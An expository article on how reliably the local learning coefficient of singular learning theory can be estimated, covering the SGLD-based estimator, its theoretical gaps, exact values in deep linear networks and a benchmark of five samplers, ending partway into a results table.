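# How reliable are estimates of the local learning coefficient?

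## What the local learning coefficient is, how it is estimated and what theory guarantees

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss around one setting of its weights. The loss is the network's average error on its data, as a function of its weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In large networks, training usually ends at or near a degenerate minimum, where the loss is flat to second order in some directions, so changing certain combinations of weights barely changes the error. The lower the LLC, the more degenerate the minimum.

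The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models with degenerate minima. It is now a main tool of developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms in a network by measuring the network throughout training. Exact values are known for very few networks. For the rest, researchers use random sampling, with an estimator that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

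How far to trust the estimates depends partly on experiments and partly on proofs. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers against exact values in deep linear networks (DLNs), whose layers are matrices multiplied together with no nonlinearity. The existing proofs fall well short of covering what practitioners do.

### Volume scaling

Take a minimum w₀ of the loss L and a small neighbourhood around it. Let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters in that neighbourhood whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by at most δ. As δ goes to zero,

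V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and the whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. (The papers write ε for δ, but ε is also the usual letter for a sampler's step size.)

Three loss functions are simple enough to check by hand, each with two parameters that range from −1 to 1. For L = w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1. For L = w₁², the second parameter has no effect, so the region is a strip of area 4√δ and λ = 1/2. For L = w₁⁴w₂², the region is where w₁²|w₂| ≤ √δ, and integrating gives an area of 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2), so λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001, the three areas are about 0.0003, 0.04 and 0.76, out of a total of 4.

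The first case is a non-degenerate minimum, which is shaped like an ordinary bowl. In d dimensions it has λ = d/2, and the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, determines the constant c. At a degenerate minimum the determinant of the Hessian is zero and that formula fails, so the exponent λ is used to measure size instead. Lau and colleagues also proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, unlike simple measures of flatness based on the Hessian.

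*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives L = a²b² as the simplest case with a logarithm. The area is of order √δ log(1/δ), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Up to a constant factor, L is also the loss of the smallest DLN, which has two layers of one weight each, when the function to learn is zero.

Two perfect solutions of the same problem can differ in degeneracy, so the LLC depends on the point where it is measured. In the third example, every point on either axis has zero loss. Near (0, 0.5) the loss behaves like w₁⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, while near (0.5, 0) it behaves like w₂² and the LLC is 1/2. An estimator that moves from one solution to the other will give the wrong answer.

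### Why researchers track it over training

The reason is Watanabe's free energy formula. After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives the region around w₀ a weight of roughly exp(−nLₙ(w₀) − λ log n), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples, so a lower loss and a lower LLC both raise the weight. A region with a higher loss (by ΔL) but a lower LLC (by Δλ) therefore dominates as long as n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL. With ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = 50, the region with the lower loss takes over at about 670,000 examples. On this picture, learning jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and at a typical jump the loss falls while the LLC rises.

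Developmental interpretability applies the picture to ordinary training and looks for stages in the LLC curve. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward), and describes the expected pattern as "opposing staircases". The step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent is a conjecture. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two open, and Levine lists it as a central open question. All of this work requires changes in the estimate to reflect changes in the network, but it doesn't require the LLC to be right in absolute terms.

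### The estimator

Lau and colleagues measure how much the loss rises, on average, when one moves at random near w₀:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ), with β = 1/log n.

The expectation E is taken over the localized tempered posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² ). The first term gives more weight to parameters with low loss, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly it does so. The second term contributes a Gaussian factor that keeps w near w₀, and increasing the localization γ keeps it closer.

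This gives λ because, if the volume grows as δ^λ, the amount of parameter space with excess loss near u is proportional to u^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβu) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. When the multiplicity is 2, the same argument gives a value that is too low by about 1/log(nβ), or 0.09 at n = 10⁶ with β = 1/log n. This choice of β comes from Watanabe, who showed that it makes the expected total loss nE[Lₙ(w)] match the free energy to leading order.

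The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the mean loss because it multiplies them by nβ. With n = 10⁶, nβ is about 72,400, so an error of about 0.000014 in the mean loss changes the estimate of λ by one unit. Lau and colleagues compute the reference value Lₙ(w₀) on the whole dataset, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the first batch of 500 examples. In a DLN whose labels contain almost no noise, the loss at w₀ is close to zero on every batch, so using one batch adds little error. But if the losses on single examples at w₀ had a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean loss on a batch of 500 would typically differ from the full-dataset mean by 0.0045, which is about 320 units of λ.

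To sample from the posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps on random batches of data and adds Gaussian noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) [ nβgₜ + γ(wₜ − w₀) ] + √ε ηₜ.

Here gₜ is the gradient of the mean loss on the current batch, ηₜ is a fresh standard normal vector, and the step size ε sets the scale of both the drift and the noise. The chain starts at w₀. To estimate the coefficient, one records the batch loss at every step, discards an initial stretch (the burn-in), averages the rest, subtracts the reference loss and multiplies by nβ. Hitchcock and Hoogland's DLN runs use γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, the first 45,000 of which are burn-in.

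Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not reach equilibrium and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate comes out high or overflows. They suggest checking the step size by computing the acceptance probability that a sampler with exact error correction would assign to each step, and aiming for an average of 0.9 to 0.95.

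With weak localization, the chain can move to a region of lower loss than w₀ and produce a negative estimate, while strong localization makes the Gaussian dominate the loss. A direction with curvature h should contribute 1/2 to λ, but under exact sampling it contributes (1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ), so directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) contribute almost nothing, as if they were flat. In troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10.

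### What Watanabe's theorem covers

Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimator of this form is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over datasets approaches λ as n grows. The theorem assumes that the expectation E is computed exactly, so it doesn't cover approximating E with SGLD. It also requires other conditions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland list.

- The point w₀ is a local minimum of the population loss (the loss over all possible data), and at least as degenerate as any equally good point in the neighbourhood.
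- The prior is non-zero only on a compact region, meaning a closed and bounded one, with a boundary that finitely many analytic inequalities describe.
- The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, that is, a convergent power series around each point.
- All optimal parameters in the region give the same predictions, and the mean of the log-likelihood ratio controls its mean square. Together these two make up the "relatively finite variance" condition.

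The last condition holds automatically when a DLN learns from data generated by another DLN of the same shape. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Networks with ReLU activations are not analytic, because ReLU has a kink at zero. A trained network is also only approximately at a minimum, and the same data both select w₀ and evaluate it, although Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their DLN experiments.

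Even when every condition holds, convergence is slow. Lau and colleagues give an expansion in which a single dataset adds a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 100 and n = 10⁶ that is about 1.9, and halving it would take 10²⁴ examples. This 2% error is tolerable for most purposes, but better sampling will not remove it.

The larger problem is that the Gaussian is positive everywhere, so the region is not compact and the theorem does not apply to the estimator that people use. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this. They derive that the localized estimator recovers a coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted posterior, and they conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

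Some such conditions are necessary. In the earlier example L = w₁⁴w₂², the LLC at w₀ = (0.5, 0) is 1/2. For any fixed γ, the Gaussian only changes the constant c, so as n grows the posterior concentrates around the more degenerate line w₁ = 0 and the coefficient becomes 1/4. γ would have to grow with n to exclude that line in the limit.

Elliott and colleagues have since proved a version of Watanabe's expectation formula for local minima that are not global, again under a finite variance condition. Their theorem also uses a neighbourhood with a sharp edge, and their experiments replace it with a Gaussian.

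### Why guarantees for the sampler fail

All of this assumes exact samples. The known results for SGLD, surveyed in Hitchcock and Hoogland's paper, are discouraging. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden proved in 2011 that unadjusted Langevin steps (SGLD with exact gradients) diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

For example, with the loss L = w⁴, one step without noise or localization multiplies w by 1 − 2nβεw². Once w² exceeds 1/(nβε), this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than the last. Gaussian noise gives every step some chance of reaching that range, so a chain that runs forever will eventually diverge.

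DLNs have this kind of gradient. Each entry of a product of N matrices is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, and the loss squares these entries. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the leading terms cancel with probability zero, so the loss has degree 2N and its gradient has degree 2N − 1.

Positive results about SGLD usually assume that the gradient is globally Lipschitz, so it grows at most linearly. Others assume that an auxiliary function with bounded second derivatives dominates the squared gradient. Such a function grows at most quadratically, but the squared gradient for an N-layer DLN has degree 4N − 2. Both assumptions therefore hold only for N = 1, a single matrix with a non-degenerate minimum, so the standard theorems don't cover any DLN with a degenerate minimum.

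The risk that a chain of 50,000 steps will diverge depends on the step size ε. For L = w⁴, n = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the region where SGLD can diverge begins at |w| ≈ 3.7, while typical samples have |w| ≈ 0.04, so divergence is possible but very unlikely. At ε = 10⁻³ the region begins at |w| ≈ 0.12, and a long chain will probably reach it. The divergence theorems concern behaviour over unlimited time and space, but estimating the LLC only requires the chain to behave well near w₀ for a limited time. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue for local guarantees for this reason, though no such guarantee yet explains why SGLD estimates are often accurate in deep linear networks.

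They call the missing piece the chain's "effective support", meaning the region it explores in practice. A rough calculation (the author's own) suggests that step size and chain length, rather than γ, mostly kept the chain local when Lau and colleagues studied DLNs with about ten million parameters. With γ = 1, the Gaussian allows each parameter a spread of 1. But they ran 50,000 steps at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, so in a flat direction the noise moves a parameter by only about √(50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03.

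### A step-size calculation

The effect of the step size is easy to compute exactly in one case. (This calculation too is the author's own.) Let L = w², with exact gradients and negligible localization, and write a = 2nβ. Each SGLD step is then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − εa/2) wₜ + √ε ηₜ.

The variance settles where v = (1 − εa/2)²v + ε, which gives v = 1/(a(1 − εa/4)). Since λ̂ = nβv,

λ̂ = (1/2) / (1 − εa/4).

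The true value is 1/2. At εa = 0.1 the estimate is 0.51. At εa = 1 it is 0.67, a third too high, although the chain looks stable. For εa ≥ 4 the chain has no stationary distribution. With n = 10⁶, these three values of εa correspond to step sizes of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so a 40-fold increase in step size separates an excellent estimate from none.

In gentle directions, the chain spreads out too slowly. It starts at w₀ with zero variance, and after t steps its variance has reached only a fraction 1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2t) of its final value, where a now stands for nβ times the curvature in that direction. In the ten-million-parameter runs just mentioned, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.015 for the variance to reach 63% of its final value by the end of burn-in. Much flatter directions add almost nothing to the estimate, even if they are not truly degenerate. A network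 has both steep and gentle directions, but plain SGLD uses one step size for all of them.

### Two theory papers of 2026

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) bounds the distance between the distribution that SGLD settles into and the intended one. The bound is proportional to the step size if the batch noise has a finite fourth moment, and to the square root of the step size if only the variance is finite.

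For a standard normal target with exact gradients, they give a stationary variance of 2/(2 − h) at step size h. Setting h = εa/2 gives the factor 1/(1 − εa/4) above. Their formula for noisy gradients gives a larger variance. If the gradient error has a standard deviation of 2, in units where the target has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate at εa = 0.1 rises from 0.51 to 0.56.

The theorem does not cover LLC estimation because it requires every curvature of the negative log-density to lie between two fixed positive numbers everywhere. At a degenerate minimum, some curvatures of the loss are zero. The localizing Gaussian raises them to γ at w₀, but curvature can still be negative nearby. For the two-weight DLN with loss a²b², with γ = 1 and n = 10⁶, one curvature is already negative at a = b = 0.003. Curvature also has no upper bound for any DLN with two or more layers, since the loss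 has degree at least four.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how Langevin dynamics moves along a set of degenerate minima as the inverse temperature goes to infinity. Larsson divides the set into strata, each with a single LLC and multiplicity, and shows that the dynamics drifts towards more singular strata, which have lower LLC. The drift grows without limit near such a stratum. It occurs because the region of low loss is wider there. For example, when L = w₁⁴w₂², the band of low loss around the line w₂ = 0 has a width proportional to 1/w₁², so random motion carries the chain towards w₁ = 0, where the band is wider.

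This setting only partly overlaps with LLC estimation. It includes degenerate minima, and Larsson shows that a fixed Gaussian term reweights the limit without removing the pull. But the analysis assumes continuous time, analytic losses and noise of equal strength in all directions, so it leaves out errors from finite steps and, in general, from batches. It also concerns the loss on a fixed sample, whereas SLT uses the population loss. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the dynamics converges to it, and does not bound the error of an LLC estimate.

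It does suggest that an estimate can go wrong because the chain moves to a line with a different LLC. For L = w₁⁴w₂², a chain that starts at (0.5, 0), where the LLC is 1/2, needs on average about 0.25/ε steps to reach the line w₁ = 0, where the LLC is 1/4 (author's calculation from Larsson's limiting equation). At ε = 10⁻⁶ that is 250,000 steps, so a chain of 50,000 steps will usually still be near the line w₂ = 0, where it started. At ε = 10⁻⁵ it is 25,000 steps, so a chain of the same length will usually have reached w₁ = 0 before the end of burn-in, and its estimate will have moved towards 1/4. Both step sizes are small enough to keep the chain stable, and the loss trace at ε = 10⁻⁵ would, if anything, look more settled.

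## How exact values are obtained in deep linear networks

Testing an LLC estimator requires networks whose exact LLC is known, and there are few of these. The general method for finding an exact LLC is resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns the loss near a minimum into a product of powers of the new variables, times a factor that is never zero. For L = w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u and w₂ = uv is enough. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the area element becomes |u| du dv. Adding one to the power of u in the area element and dividing by its power in the loss gives the LLC, λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

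Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists, but finding one is intractable for most networks. One reason, according to Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), is that algebraic geometers have mostly studied the problem over the complex numbers, where the answers can differ. Another is that the singular points of learning models are not isolated. Exact values or bounds exist for some mixture models, naive Bayesian networks, tree models with hidden variables and certain three-layer networks. Even for three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only bounds. DLNs are the main exception, because they have an exact formula for any depth and widths.

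### The minimum over all solutions

Miki Aoyagi published that formula in 2024. Suppose a DLN has N layers and widths d₀, …, d_N, and has to learn a linear map of rank r. Write Δᵢ = dᵢ − r for the spare width at each level. Let ℓ be the largest number for which the ℓ + 1 smallest Δᵢ add up to at least ℓ times the largest of them. Call their sum S, and let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

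λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs among those ℓ + 1 levels.

The first term comes from ordinary steep directions, which contribute 1/2 each. The rest comes from the degenerate directions in the spare width. For ten layers of width 100 and a target of rank 50, the formula gives 3,750 + 687.5 = 4,437.5 (author's calculation). A non-degenerate minimum with the same 100,000 parameters would have an LLC of 50,000.

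Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, found a much simpler way to state the result. Aoyagi's λ is exactly half the codimension of the set of all weights whose product is the target matrix, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set. When all widths equal d and the target is zero, λ is d(d + 1)/4 for any depth of at least d layers.

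Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum LLC over all optimal parameters. Any particular solution can have a higher one.

### The value at a particular solution

The difference already appears in a network with two 2×2 layers whose product must be zero. Up to constants, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. The network has eight parameters, so a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 4.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the three pieces of the solution set. In one piece W₁ = 0 and W₂ is free, and in another W₂ = 0 and W₁ is free. Both have codimension 4. The third consists of pairs of singular matrices whose product is zero, and has codimension 3. The minimum LLC is therefore 3/2.

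All three pieces meet at W₁ = W₂ = 0, where the LLC is 3/2. At W₁ = identity, W₂ = 0, the LLC is 2. Every matrix near the identity is invertible, so the product V = W₂W₁ can replace W₂ as a coordinate. The loss is then the sum of the squares of V's four entries, which each contribute 1/2 to the LLC, and the four entries of W₁ have no effect. If an estimator returned exactly 2 at this point and the experimenter compared that estimate with the minimum LLC, 3/2, it would look 33% too high.

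The pieces that pass through a solution depend only on the ranks of its layers and of the products of consecutive layers. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* uses ranks in the same way to divide the solutions of a linear network into manifolds of various dimensions. The 2×2 example has six possible combinations of ranks. The LLC is 2 in the two where one layer is zero and the other is invertible, and 3/2 in the other four.

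This suggests that the LLC at any solution is half the codimension of the largest piece that passes through it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this only for the minimum, but expect it to hold at every solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local version as a theorem and use it without proving it.

I don't think this matters much for the benchmark.

Half the local codimension is an upper bound on the LLC for any analytic loss, so if the unproved part of the rule is wrong at some point, the true LLC there is lower than the benchmark's value. The value is certain at any point on one of the largest pieces of the whole set, because the upper bound there equals the proven minimum.

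### Earlier tests

Researchers had compared SGLD estimates with values from Aoyagi's formula before the benchmark existed. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) did so for DLNs with up to 100 million parameters and reported accurate estimates. Lau and colleagues' paper on the estimator, published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, included tests up to the same size.

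Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) in a small ReLU network, and the two samplers' estimates agreed. MALA accepts or rejects each proposed step to remove the error from finite step size, so the agreement is evidence that finite steps and random batches caused little error in that network. But both estimates could still differ from the true LLC, because the samplers target the same localized tempered posterior and could both explore it too slowly.

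In the deep linear network tests, Lau and colleagues filled the layers with random numbers and set some rows or columns to zero to lower the rank. They then compared the estimate at that random solution with Aoyagi's minimum. This is a problem because the minimum is only a lower bound on the true value there.

The gap can be large. Suppose that only one of the ten width-100 layers lacks full rank. The other nine are invertible, so the same substitution as in the 2×2 case gives an LLC of 100²/2 = 5,000. If the target has rank 50, the minimum is 4,437.5, and a perfect estimate would look 13% too high compared with the minimum. If the target is zero, the minimum is 2,750, and a perfect estimate would look 82% too high (author's calculations). In the rank-50 case, an estimate that was 11% too low would look exactly right. The early agreement is therefore better evidence that the estimates are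 roughly the right size than that they are accurate to within a few percent.

### How the benchmark builds its test points

The first version of the benchmark, from July 2025, had the same problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated their networks in the same way as Lau and colleagues and treated Aoyagi's minimum as the LLC at each random solution. The revised version replaces these networks with two kinds of test point whose LLCs can be computed separately.

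Hitchcock and Hoogland now build each test point in three steps.

1. They draw a number of layers and a single width d for all of them, from ranges that depend on the size class.
2. For a *special* parameter, they draw a rank r between 0 and d/2 and make every layer the same diagonal matrix, with r ones followed by zeros. For a *generic* parameter, they draw a separate rank between 1 and d for each layer, put that many ones on the diagonal and shuffle the rows and columns. If the product of the layers is zero, they start again.
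3. They draw random invertible matrices P₀, …, P_N and replace each layer Wᵢ with PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹.

At a special parameter, every product of consecutive layers has rank r, the lowest rank compatible with the target. All the pieces of the solution set meet there, so the LLC equals Aoyagi's minimum. Generic parameters are usually less degenerate, and the local rule gives their LLCs.

The third step is a random change of basis. In the product of the layers, each inner P cancels with its inverse. P₀ and P_N remain and change the target, but they change the loss only by bounded factors, which doesn't affect the exponent. Without this step, the weights would all be zeros and ones, and the flat directions would line up with individual weights. That could give an unrealistic advantage to samplers that adjust the step size of each weight separately.

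Each P is a random rotation or reflection, then a stretch, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors lie between e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 and e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose this conservative range by trial and error to keep the weights numerically stable. As a result, the non-zero singular values of every layer, and of every product of consecutive layers, lie between about 0.37 and 2.7 (author's calculation). The test points therefore have fewer directions that are nearly flat but not truly degenerate than trained networks usually have. Plain SGLD explores such directions too slowly.

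Relative errors at special parameters can also be misleading. In the ten-layer example with rank 50, ordinary steep directions contribute 3,750 of the 4,437.5 total, so an estimator that missed the degenerate part completely would be only 15% too low. But when r = 0, the whole value comes from the degenerate part.

The special parameters come in four size classes, named for their approximate parameter counts: 100K, 1M, 10M and 100M. Generic parameters are included only for networks with up to about 10K parameters. To find the exact value at a generic parameter, a program has to list every piece of the solution set that passes through that point and solve an integer optimization problem for each. Each problem is manageable, but the number of pieces grows very quickly with network size. By Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula, a network with 20 layers of width 10, which has only 2,000 parameters,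 has 184,756 pieces of the largest dimension alone when the target is zero (author's calculation). Only some of the pieces pass through a typical generic point, but listing them still becomes infeasible in larger networks. So at the sizes closest to real networks, the benchmark tests only the most degenerate solutions.

### Stronger degeneracy

The half-codimension rule gives exact values for DLNs, but it also limits what these networks can test. For analytic losses in general, the LLC can be well below half the codimension. In the earlier example L = w₁⁴w₂², the solutions near (0, 0.5) form a line of codimension 1, but the LLC there is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance from the line. In a DLN, the loss rises quadratically around most solutions, and the slower rises occur where pieces of the solution set meet. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call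 these networks "mildly singular" for this reason. Good performance on DLNs therefore doesn't establish that a sampler can handle stronger degeneracy.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes exact LLCs at the origin for some harder cases, polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer. Several of the values are below 0.2, whereas half the codimension would be at least 0.5. SGLD's estimates were too low in every configuration where it produced a number, and it failed numerically in the largest ones. With activations of degree 2, the error grew from 9.7% at depth 1 to 75.2% at depth 5.

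Part of this error may come from the settings. The chains ran for 10,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵, which in a flat direction moves a weight by only about √(10,000 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.3. In the deeper networks, the loss near the origin grows as a high power of the distance, so it has barely risen at 0.3, and a chain that gets no farther will underestimate the LLC. Longer chains might do better, but these settings are ordinary, and in a network without a known LLC, one could not detect an error of this size from the estimate alone.

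## How accurate five samplers are against the exact values

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four samplers that modify its update rule. The main weakness of plain SGLD is that it must use the same step size in steep and gentle directions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this problem, which ordinary gradient descent shares.

Extending the earlier step-size calculation to two groups of directions gives an idea of how large the errors can be (author's calculation, with exact gradients and negligible localization). Suppose half the directions are 100,000 times as steep as the other half, and a chain runs for 50,000 steps with the first 45,000 as burn-in. If the step size is small enough to overestimate the steep half by only 3%, the gentle half reaches about 5% of its proper contribution, and the total is 46% too low. With a step about 14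 times as large, the estimate is 52% too high for the steep half and 52% too low for the gentle half, so the errors cancel and the total is exactly right.

### What each sampler changes

RMSPropSGLD comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*. It keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of v:

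vₜ = b vₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) gₜ², εₜ = ε / (√vₜ + s).

The small constant s prevents division by zero. Weights with smaller gradients take larger steps and receive more noise. By default, Li and colleagues set b to 0.99, so the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. They first tested the method on a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 0.16 and 1. Over a wide range of step sizes, it recovered the variances more accurately than SGLD, and its successive samples were less correlated. At very small step sizes, the two methods performed about equally because neither chain moved much.

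In the example with two groups of directions, the typical gradient grows as the square root of the curvature. Dividing by the typical gradient shrinks the effective disparity from 100,000 to about 316, and a chain of the same length can then estimate both halves to within 3% (author's calculation). But this only works if the steep and gentle directions line up with individual weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* points out that RMSProp scales each coordinate separately, so it cannot fully even out curvature in rotated directions. The benchmark deliberately rotates the directions with a random change of basis.

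RMSPropSGLD has two other advantages that remain after the rotation (author's reasoning). Dividing by the size of the gradient adjusts the overall step to each network, so one value of ε can suit networks of different widths and depths. It also limits how far the loss gradient can move a weight in one step. Since vₜ is at least (1 − b)gₜ², this movement cannot exceed nβε/(2√(1 − b)), which is 5nβε when b = 0.99. Plain SGLD has no such limit, so in a DLN one overshoot can lead to ever larger ones.

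AdamSGLD adds a memory of past gradients. The original version, from *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (Kim, Song and Liang, 2020), adds a multiple of an Adam-style term to the current gradient and leaves the noise unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version replaces the current gradient with a running average of gradients and scales each weight's step and noise as RMSPropSGLD does. The benchmark results are for this "Adam-like" version and may not apply to the original.

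The last two samplers give the chain momentum. In stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), the gradient and the noise change a velocity, which changes the weights, and a friction term α slows the motion. A push in one direction persists for about 1/α steps, which helps where the slope is gentle but consistent. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also adjusts the friction as it runs, raising it when the chain moves too fast and lowering it when the chain moves too slowly. This can compensate for the extra noise from random batches. Both samplers still use one step size for all weights.

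### The runs

For each sampler, step size and size class, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran 100 learning problems, each with its own randomly drawn network and optimal parameter. Every run started at its problem's optimal parameter and took 50,000 steps, the first 90% of which were burn-in, with n = 10⁶, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. They ran only one chain per problem because they preferred to use the computing time for more architectures. In the first version of the benchmark, 100 problems took about 7 GPU hours in the 100M class and 0.9 in the 100K class, and all the DLN experiments took about 1,000 GPU hours in total.

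One chain is probably enough to keep random error small. For a direction with εa = 0.1, in the notation of the earlier calculation, the 5,000 retained steps are equivalent to about 256 independent samples, so chance alone gives that direction's contribution an error of about 9%. Averaging over 1,000 such directions reduces the error to 0.3% (author's calculation). So if a sampler's relative error varies a lot between problems, the cause is more likely to be a bias that differs between networks than random error in a single chain.

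The benchmark does not vary γ, although γ can affect the estimates. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), repeated estimates for one trained model changed log-linearly with γ at several step sizes.

### Accuracy at special parameters

At the special parameters, which are the most degenerate solutions, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because estimates range from near zero at very small step sizes to far too high at very large ones. The average is therefore likely to match the true value at some step size in between, even if only because errors in steep and gentle directions cancel. Elliott and colleagues list the size of the bias from a constant step size as an open problem, so there is no formula for correcting it.

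The width of the range of good step sizes and the variation in estimates within it are more useful measures. Plain SGLD had a narrow range, because a significant fraction of its runs diverged and returned no estimate at the step sizes where its mean error was close to zero. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range, and they combined low average error with low variance better than the other three samplers.

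The advantage of the two adaptive samplers varied with network size. It was clear in the 1M and 10M classes. At 100M they were still the best, but by a narrower margin. At 100K they still appeared better, though Hitchcock and Hoogland call the results "less clear" and suggest that the best sampler may depend on scale. One can't safely extrapolate to larger networks, because there are only four size classes and the margin is widest in the middle ones.

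A likely reason SGLD has so much trouble at special parameters is that the chain has to travel far in the degenerate directions before the loss rises noticeably. For example, with ten layers of width 10, a target of rank 5, and inputs between −10 and 10 as in the benchmark's first version, SGLD needs a step size of roughly 10⁻⁶ to spread far enough in these directions during burn-in. But the steepest directions become unstable at about 8 × 10⁻⁸ (author's rough calculation), so no single step size works for both. Running for longer would help only if the chain were more than ten times as long.

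### Ranking networks correctly

Because developmental interpretability mostly relies on changes in the LLC, Hitchcock and Hoogland also report the order preservation rate, the share of pairs of test networks that the estimates rank in the same order as the true LLCs. Random guessing would rank about half of the pairs correctly. In the larger classes, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved the order well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ranked networks well at some step sizes that were too small to give accurate values.

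This test is easier than it looks because the pairs come from networks of different widths and depths. At a special parameter of a network of width d, the LLC always lies between about 0.25d² and 0.47d² (author's calculation from Aoyagi's formula). A network at least 1.4 times as wide as another therefore has the higher LLC, whatever their depths and ranks. In the first version's 100M class, widths ranged from 500 to 3,000, and two widths drawn uniformly from that range differ by at least this factor about 60% of the time. Ranking the networks by width alone would order all of those pairs correctly, and many of the rest.

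Good ranking at small step sizes is also ambiguous, because an estimator could rank these networks fairly well without having measured their degeneracy. A chain that has barely started to move has spread by the same small amount in every direction, so its estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures at w₀. Both that sum and the LLC tend to be higher in wider networks and for targets of higher rank.

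Comparing nearby checkpoints of one network is a different task. Their true LLCs may differ by only a few percent, which makes the comparison harder, but any bias the checkpoints share cancels out. The benchmark has no pairs of this kind, so it is unknown which effect is larger. It would be worth adding several solutions in one DLN whose exact LLCs are close together.

### Noticing that the step size is too large

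RMSPropSGLD fails visibly when the step size is too large, which helps users choose a step size for a network whose true LLC is unknown. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of parameters, and its loss trace shows large spikes. A user can raise the step size until this happens and then reduce it. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore consider the sudden failure an advantage.

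AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't look obviously wrong. A user could easily settle on a step size that gives a smooth trace and a plausible but badly inaccurate estimate. Checking the estimate against the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of parameters, is of little help. In the ten-layer example, the true LLC is 4,437.5 and the maximum is 50,000, so an estimate could be eleven times the true value and still fall below the maximum.

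The sudden failure of RMSPropSGLD marks only the upper end of the usable range of step sizes. Too small a step produces a steady trace and an underestimate, with no comparable warning. A run that avoids the sudden failure can still be inaccurate, as the results at generic parameters show.

### The results at generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested generic parameters, which are usually less degenerate than special ones, only in networks with up to roughly 10,000 parameters. They also tested special parameters in networks of that size. For each sampler, they chose the step size with the best average accuracy separately for special and generic parameters, though only SGHMC ended up with two different values. This favors the samplers, since nobody can tune the step size against the exact value in a real network.

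| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
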